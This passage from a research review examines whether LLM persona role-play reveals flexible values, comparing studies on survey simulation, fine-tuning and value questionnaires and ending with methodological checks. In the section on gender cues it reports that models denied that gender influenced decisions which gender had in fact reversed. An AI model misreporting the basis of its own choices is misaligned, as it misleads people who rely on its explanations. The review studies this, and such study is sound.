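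LPP needs the published results of the survey it simulates but not individual answers, although the researchers had used individual answers from the CEK to choose LPP's settings. The prompt must also name every issue in advance. When the researchers stated deviations on only three of the five CEK issues, the other two remained as strongly linked to the rest as with plain profiles. Because the deviations are random, LPP can't be used to find out which real Democrats disagree with their party, or why.

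### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular kind of data, can teach a model how varied a group's answers are. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained four small models on answers to the GSS, the ANES and the World Values Survey. They measured how often two answers from the same demographic group match. On a yes-or-no question, two answers match half the time if the group splits evenly and 82% of the time if it splits 90 to 10.

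Before training, three of the models produced matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did on a typical question. After training on about 3,000 examples, each of them one person's answer to one question, all four models were within 10% of the human rate on all three surveys. Training on too little data could make answers match more often. The smaller Qwen model started close to the human rate, but early in training its answers on the GSS matched 2.2 times as often as people's.

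The researchers also proved that the difference between the model's matching rate and the human one can't exceed

√(KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's),

where KL divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. A model that learns the human distribution well must therefore also get its variety right. The reverse doesn't hold. A group that splits 70 to 30 has the same matching rate as one that splits 30 to 70, so a correct rate is compatible with a reversed group difference. The groups were also demographic rather than political, and the study doesn't show what happens to the party gap.

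*The Limits of Simulated Societies* reports a less favourable result. After training on the World Values Survey, its Llama-based model gave the same answer for every persona when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. That answer was correct 79% of the time, so accuracy alone would not reveal that the answers never varied. The two studies may not conflict, because Skobelev and colleagues used the probabilities of all the options, while the other study used only the most likely option, which hides any minority opinion the model has learned.

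Fine-tuning needs human data, though not necessarily for every new question. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on 1,000 records made its answers to other surveys more realistic overall.

### Interviewing the people to be simulated

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* uses the most data. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives, work, health and politics. The participants also completed surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later. Claude Opus 5.5 then simulated each person from either a demographic profile or the interview and survey answers, excluding the GSS questions it had to predict.

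| | Demographic profile | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The richer information removed 57% to 60% of each error. The correlation with ideology depends on both the distance between groups and the spread within them. Multiplying the correlation by the spread ratio gives a rough estimate of the distance alone, if ideology varies as much among the simulated people as among the participants. On that assumption, the distance fell from about 1.5 times the human distance to about 1.3 times.

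Simulations built from a paragraph that participants had written about themselves agreed more often with a demographic stereotype than with the person, by 15.6 percentage points. With the interview and survey, the simulations agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points. The accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups also fell, from 7.9 points to 5.2, which is as large as the gap in how consistently the groups answered when asked twice. However, the accuracy gap between groups with different levels of religious attendance grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

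The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict. When the model was given interviews and surveys, this removed a median of 69% of the distortion across eight measures, compared with 53.5% for Claude without such training. With demographic profiles alone, fine-tuning removed only 28%. The fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer in economic games, so training on human answers doesn't guarantee variety on every task.

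After designing the study and collecting the data, several of the researchers founded or invested in companies that sell simulations of people.

Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A much shorter interview might work nearly as well, since removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy on the GSS only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Such a simulation still can't replace the first survey of a group, because researchers must interview the group's members to build it. It can save money only if researchers then ask the simulated people many more questions on subjects that the interviews cover.

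## Does a large shift under a persona show that a value is flexible?

A large shift under a persona shows that a model can portray someone who answers differently, but it is poor evidence that the model's own value is flexible. The size of the shift also depends on how much the real groups differ, how much the model exaggerates that difference, and how far its default answer is from public opinion.

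The opposite conclusion is tempting. Suppose a model's answer about respect for authority rises by a point when a researcher tells it to answer as a conservative, while its answer about caring for the weak stays the same. The researcher infers that the model's commitment on authority is weak and its commitment to care is firm. This argument has four premises:

1. The default answer expresses a commitment of the model's own.
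2. The persona prompt puts that commitment under pressure.
3. Under equal pressure, a weaker commitment gives way further.
4. The pressure was equal for both values.

The third premise is reasonable, but the others are doubtful. A default answer can come from the format of the question, as when GPT-3.5 chose whichever political label was listed last. A persona prompt asks for another person's answer, so a model that gives one hasn't abandoned a view of its own, just as an actor who plays a thief hasn't abandoned honesty. And the word "conservative" carries much more information about authority than about care, so the prompt didn't put equal pressure on the two values.

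Inferring that a value is firm because the answer didn't shift is no safer. The answer may stay the same because the real groups agree, because the model hasn't learned that they differ, because the default answer already matches the persona, or because the scale leaves no room for a shift.

### Portraying, being steered and behaving differently

"Flexible" can mean that a model can portray people with other values. It can also mean that the model's answers as itself are easy to steer, for example by mentioning where the user lives, or that its conduct changes, so that it gives different advice or makes different decisions. A large shift under a persona directly shows only that the model can portray other values, because a model that does this very well could still give every user the same advice.

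Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared prompts that separate some of these meanings. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 combinations of country and language. The first prompt was only a translation of the question. The others also said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows the average distance from the model's default answer in English, on a scale from 0 to 1.

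| | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.193 | 0.261 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 0.192 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | 0.168 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | 0.169 | 0.216 | 0.255 |

All four models shifted their answers most when they predicted someone else's answer, which doesn't require them to adopt any value. A model's answers can therefore shift a lot without the model becoming less committed to its own values. Mentioning the user's country without telling the models to adapt shifted their answers about four fifths as much as the persona did. This is better evidence that a model's own answers can be steered, although the models may have treated the mention as a request for a local answer.

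Most of the shift did not bring the model's answers closer to those of real people. Wedgwood and colleagues also measured how much closer each prompt brought the model to the country's survey results. This gain cannot exceed the shift, and for personas it was 9% to 27% of the shift, depending on the model.

The topic also mattered. When GPT-5.4 predicted answers about religion, its predictions came 0.38 closer to the survey on average, so they must have shifted at least that far. Egypt, Jordan and China differ greatly in religiosity, so a model has to shift its answers a long way to predict them well. Ranking values by shift size might still make religiosity look like this model's most flexible value.

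### What a persona shift is made of

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, separates the components. Let *h* be the average answer of the whole public, *h_g* the average of the group that the persona belongs to, and *m₀* the model's default answer. Suppose that

persona answer = h + λ(h_g − h) + noise.

When λ is 1, the persona matches the group. When λ is 2, it is twice as far from the public average as the real group is. Subtracting the default gives the persona shift:

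shift = λ(h_g − h) + (h − m₀) + noise.

The first term combines the real difference between the group and the public with the model's exaggeration of that difference. The second term is the distance between the model's default answer and the public's, which does not depend on the group. Subtracting one persona's shift from that of an opposed persona, such as a liberal's from a conservative's, removes only the second term.

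Here is an invented case on a scale from 0 to 5, with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and no noise.

| | Authority | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Real liberals and conservatives | 2.0 and 3.0 | 3.9 and 3.7 |
| Liberal and conservative personas | 1.5 and 3.5 | 4.2 and 3.4 |
| Default answer | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Shift under the liberal persona | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Shift under the conservative persona | +1.1 | −1.4 |
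| Human gap | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Model gap | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gap ratio | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Authority seems more flexible if we compare the raw gaps between the personas (2.0 for authority, 0.8 for care), but care seems more flexible if we compare the gap ratios (2.0 for authority, 4.0 for care). The shifts from the default also give conflicting results, since authority moves more under the liberal persona and care moves more under the conservative one. The conservative persona lowers care by 1.4 points, of which 1.0 comes from the default's distance from the public. The other 0.4 comes from how the persona portrays conservatives, and an accurate portrayal would account for 0.1 of that.

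None of these rankings measures commitment, because the equation has no term for it. The default is only a starting point, and the shift would be the same whether the model held it firmly or loosely.

Someone who wants to defend the inference could add such a term. Suppose the default leaks into the role-play, so that

persona answer = c × default + (1 − c) × portrayal.

A large *c* would then count as resistance. A researcher can't work out *c* from the size of the shift alone, because a weak portrayal and a strong default can produce the same small shift. But the researcher could estimate the portrayal separately by having the model predict the group's answers. If the prediction is 2 points from the default and the role-played answer is only 1.5 points from it, *c* is 0.25. If the answer on a value shifts in prediction but not in role-play, that value may be firm.

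The averages that Wedgwood and colleagues report would put *c* between 0.08 for Claude and 0.26 for GPT-5.4. These figures are rough because they come from average distances that ignore direction. The English version of every prompt, including the prediction prompt, also had an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" when unsure.

### Defaults near the top of the scale

Models' default answers can be far from the public average. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ to 15 models, first with no persona and then with 100 varied personas. Without a persona, the models averaged 4.11 out of 5 on care (the harm foundation) and 4.41 on fairness. Politically moderate Americans average about 3.4 on both. On loyalty, authority and purity, the models' averages were within 0.2 points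 of the moderates'.

A persona that answered exactly like a moderate American would therefore lower the average model's care score by 0.7 points and its fairness score by 1.0, and barely change the other three. If we measured flexibility by the shift from the default, care and fairness would count as the models' most flexible values.

Care and fairness would be the least flexible foundations if judged by the spread across the 100 personas. Costa and colleagues call this spread moral susceptibility. They take the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings for each question, then average these standard deviations over the questions. Across the 15 models, susceptibility averages 0.63 for care and 0.55 for fairness, and their overall results imply an average of 0.91 for the other three foundations.

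The values that start nearest the top of the scale move least from persona to persona, as one would expect if the scale were limiting them. GPT-4o mini's default score on care was 5.00, the maximum, so a persona who cares more than the default can't raise it. If every persona were like that, the value would look fixed. But across all 100 personas, GPT-4o mini's care ratings had a spread of 0.50, because some personas scored below the default.

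The scale may not be the whole explanation. The models' values on care and fairness may be less flexible than those on purity, or people who match the personas may differ less on care and fairness than on purity. Costa and colleagues have no answers from such people, so their results can't separate these possibilities. Costa and colleagues suggest that susceptibility reflects regularities in how the training text describes people's moral traits. If so, susceptibility measures what the models have learned about people more than how flexible their own values are.

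### Questionnaires and realistic replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether persona shifts carry over to ordinary use, in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They gave seven open models eight demographic personas, each with the instruction to "think, behave, and talk accordingly", and had the models answer the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). They compared the shifts in the ten values with the real differences among 37,398 people in the European Social Survey.

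Song and colleagues then tested something closer to everyday behaviour. They calculated the probability each model assigned, with and without a persona, to replies in a dataset called Value Portrait. It contains 104 real requests for advice or opinions, with five possible replies to each. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and these ratings linked many of the replies to particular values. If a persona makes a model more traditional, replies linked to tradition should become more probable.

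The table shows how well the direction of the shifts matched the human pattern, measured by the cosine similarity between two lists of ten shifts. The similarity is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite, and it does not depend on the overall size of the shifts.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Realistic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | 0.42 | −0.59 |
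| Female | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Below university | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| University or above | 0.10 | −0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

On the questionnaires, the personas mostly shifted in the same direction as people, but too far. The researchers divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the ten values in the default profile, which gave 0.67 for the PVQ-40, 0.71 for the PVQ-21 and 0.20 for people, so the personas shifted 3 to 3.5 times as much as people did. In the realistic replies, the average match with the human pattern was essentially zero.

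### What the default adds to these results

In this comparison, Song and colleagues measured each persona's shift from the model's default, but each human group's shift from the average of the whole European sample. Only the model shifts therefore include the default's distance from the public. For example, the male and female personas both rated stimulation higher than the default did, by 0.66 and 0.26 points on the PVQ-40. Men in the European sample rated it 0.09 points above the sample average, and women rated it 0.08 points below.

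Subtracting one persona's shift from its opposite's removes this problem. The next table shows the results for each pair, using the published PVQ-40 shifts. Each entry is the average absolute gap across the ten values, on a six-point scale. The last column gives an estimate of λ, calculated as the multiple of the human gaps that best fits the model's gaps.

| Opposed personas | Human gap | Model gap | Cosine | λ |
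|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 2.1 |
| Aged 20–39 and 80 or over | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 2.3 |
| Right-wing and left-wing | 0.14 | 1.87 | 0.86 | 11 |
| Below university and university | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

The weakest cases look better when personas are compared with each other instead of with the default. The female persona's cosine was only 0.06, but the difference between the male and female personas matches the human difference fairly well (0.66). On the PVQ-21, the university persona's cosine rises from −0.42 to 0.63 when the less educated persona is subtracted. These personas seemed to fail partly because the default was an unsuitable starting point.

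The exaggeration also varies widely around the average of 3 to 3.5. The personas exaggerated age and gender differences roughly twofold, understated educational ones by about half, and exaggerated political ones about elevenfold. (On the PVQ-21, the version Europeans had answered, λ is about 12 for politics and between 1.1 and 2.0 for the rest.) The political figure is probably too high as a general estimate, because the human groups include people who lean only slightly left or right, and the survey pools 30 countries where these labels may go with different values. Even so, raw shifts can be misleading. The models' values moved most under political personas, but among the people surveyed the largest differences were between the young and the old.

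In the realistic replies, opposed personas moved the values in nearly the same direction. In Song and colleagues' value-by-value figures, the cosine between the male and female shifts is 0.93, and for the other pairs it is 0.86 to 0.92. Song and colleagues describe these shifts as incoherent because opposed personas have cosines of opposite sign with the human pattern, but a shared shift would also produce those signs. Real men and women lie on opposite sides of the average, so if both personas move the same way, one is bound to match the human pattern and the other to miss it, which almost automatically gives an overall average near zero.

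The personas evidently changed the replies, but most of the change had little to do with who the persona was. Perhaps any instruction to play a person has this effect. The scoring may also contribute, since it adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a reply. If a persona made long replies less probable, the values that happen to be linked to long replies would appear to fall.

It is harder to tell whether the small remaining difference between opposed personas matches the human one, because the published shifts for replies are all scaled to the same length. If the original lengths were also equal, the cosines would run from −0.62 for politics to 0.08 for gender. Under that rough assumption, the conclusion that demographic differences on the questionnaire do not carry over to replies still holds.

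The replies are related to values, at least in people. Among people whose data the researchers had set aside, PVQ profiles helped predict which replies they identified with. Models are worse at identifying what the replies measure than what the questionnaire measures. When asked whether an item measured a given value, they scored 0.69 on PVQ-40 items and 0.09 on the replies, where 1 is perfect, though the second score also covers personality traits. A model can therefore apply what it has learned about conservatives or older people more easily to a questionnaire item than to a request for advice about a friend.

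The test is limited because it covers only seven open models and scores ready-made replies rather than what the models would write. The replies were at least plausible. When the researchers mixed each set of five with ten that the model had written, the best of the five typically ranked fourth of the fifteen.

In tests of other behaviour, personas also change self-descriptions more than conduct. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), a persona with strong self-regulation clearly raised the models' self-reported self-regulation, but the researchers mostly could not tell from the models' sycophancy or risk-taking whether a persona had been present. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that personas did not make self-reports match behaviour in any model when the model gave the two in separate sessions. In Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models whose self-reports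 already matched their behaviour to some degree, the match was weaker with a persona.

A persona does sometimes change a model's conduct. GPT-3, for example, gave far less to charity when prompted as a conservative than as a liberal. Evidently a persona can affect a decision when the model associates the group with that kind of decision, but whether it does has to be tested for each task.

### Decisions that are nearly tied

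A changed decision can also give the wrong impression of how firmly a model holds a value. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) wrote conflicts in which two people propose different decisions, each favouring a different Schwartz value. They varied only the two people's gender and had seven models choose between the decisions. These cues describe people in the story rather than assigning the model a persona, but they test how a small change in the prompt affects a choice between values.

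On average, 6.4% of decisions changed between two versions of the same conflict, ranging from 3.4% for Qwen3-Max to 9.6% for Llama 3 8B. Swapping a man and a woman had the largest effect (8.1%). Decisions changed slightly more often when the two values were close together in Schwartz's theory (6.6%) than when they were far apart (5.9%). In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, decisions changed most often between values that the model ranked almost equally, and its overall ranking of the ten values hardly changed.

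If a choice changes only when a push is larger than the difference between the options, the number of reversed choices mostly reflects how close the options were. Suppose a model's support for security is 5.0 and its support for self-direction is 4.9. A push of 0.2 towards self-direction reverses the choice. If support for benevolence is 5.0 and support for hedonism is 2.0, a push of 1.0 towards hedonism does not change the choice, although it is five times as strong. Counting reversed choices would therefore make security look flexible and benevolence look firm.

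Chance variation between runs can't explain the changes, because the models ran without randomness and a repeat test with one of them gave almost identical results. Some of the reversals may be due to altered wording in general, since the study didn't test an equally small change unrelated to gender, such as swapping two hair colours. But the direction of the changes suggests that gender itself plays a part. When swapping the genders reversed a decision, the model had usually sided with the woman both times (69% to 99% of such cases, depending on the model).

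Asking the models whether gender influenced their decisions would not have revealed that it did. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max labelled gender as having no influence in at least one version of every reversed decision. Five of the seven models did so in more than three quarters of cases. The two Llama models rarely did, but they chose the label "indirect influence" about 90% of the time.

### Values that swing and resist correction

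In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explicitly infer that a value is flexible if it shifts a lot under a persona. They argue that models' value answers "swing" with small changes in wording but are also rigid, because they keep returning to the same positions and resist correction. They tested 106 models on 242 items from the World Values Survey and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

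For two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers then sorted each value by the least demanding method that moved it past a threshold based on typical differences between countries. The methods were a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning and further pre-training. A prompt was enough for 12 of the 20 combinations of model and value. The researchers describe values that need training as deeply rooted, and their main examples are power and tradition.

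The classification did not transfer well to a second dataset. It was correct for 14 of the 20 combinations (70%), but for only one of the five that supposedly needed fine-tuning. On the new data, a prompt was enough in 17 cases, so labeling every value as movable by prompt would have been right 85% of the time. Of the eight values that had seemed to need more than a prompt, five moved far enough with a prompt alone. One of them was Power in Qwen2.5, which a prompt raised from 0.44 to 0.85 in the researchers' own demonstration.

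A value that doesn't move under one set of prompts may therefore move under another. Tradition is a better candidate for a firm value, since prompts failed to move it far enough to meet the threshold in either model on both datasets. But this result comes from two small models and depends on where the threshold is set.

The evidence for swinging isn't specific to values either, since it comes from a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guessed which emoji belonged to a tweet. Over five runs at low randomness, the models gave inconsistent answers for more than half of the tweets. Several emojis may suit the same tweet, so the inconsistency shows indecision about a guess and can't show how firmly a model holds a value.

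The survey results show how much the default can contribute to a shift. Most of the models' default answers were further from those of the most similar country than any two countries' answers were from each other. A model with such a default would have to shift its answers a long way to portray someone from any of these countries accurately.

### Is steerability what matters to users?

One could reply that users want to know what they can get a model to do and don't need to know its commitments. On this view, if a short instruction changes the model's answers, the value is flexible for all practical purposes.

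This is a good reason to measure steerability, and a persona shift is the right measure for some uses. A student who wants to practise arguing with a conservative needs a model that can portray one, whatever views it expresses by default. A developer may care more about whether an instruction can make the model give harmful advice than about what the model would advise without it.

But the reply replaces the original claim with a narrower one, that a certain prompt moves a certain kind of answer. Users also need the answer to move in the right direction, and most of the movement in the World Values Survey experiment did not bring models closer to the people described. The effect must also appear in the task users care about. Left-wing and right-wing personas produced large shifts on the PVQ, but their advice would probably be less distinctive.

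A persona is also an imprecise way to steer a single value. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, the right-wing persona raised power by 2.1 points on the PVQ-40 but also lowered universalism by 2.5 and benevolence by 1.5. Instructing a model to give more weight to power, and checking what else changes, makes more sense as a test of whether it will do so.

### Checks for a claim of flexibility

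A researcher who wants to call one value more flexible than another first needs human answers to the same items, to know how far an accurate persona would shift the answers. The researcher should then report the raw gap, the gap ratio and the excess in scale points, because these measures can rank the values differently. If the ranking depends on the choice of measure, the data don't support a general claim about flexibility.

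Each persona should be compared with an opposite persona and a placebo. Comparing opposites removes the effect of the distance between the model's default answers and the public's, and it can reveal movement in a value that is already at one end of its scale. The placebo is a persona with no obvious bearing on the question, such as "You are left-handed." If the placebo moves universalism by half a point, an equal shift under a conservative persona is not evidence of anything specific to conservatives.

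The prompts should signal the group in several ways, because different signals can produce gaps in opposite directions. Several lists of first names are not enough. Tonneau and colleagues found that the changes produced by different lists correlated at about 0.99, while those produced by African American English correlated with those from other signals at only about 0.49.

Asking the same question repeatedly shows how much of a shift is noise. In the study by Costa and colleagues, the typical SD of a persona's repeated answers to a question was about 0.3 points for DeepSeek V3 and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If DeepSeek V3 answers a question once under each of two personas, the difference has an SD of about 0.43 from noise alone. Averaging ten answers per persona reduces this to 0.14. Steady answers don't show that a model's values are firm, because across the 15 models, consistency under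 repetition was unrelated to how much the answers varied between personas (a correlation of −0.03).

A researcher who makes claims about a model's conduct should test its conduct, preferably on a task where people with different values are known to act differently. The researcher should run the test under the opposed and placebo personas and compare what the model does under each, because the model's explanation of what influenced it may be wrong. If the liberal and conservative personas produce different questionnaire answers but the same advice, the researcher has measured how well the model portrays liberals and conservatives.
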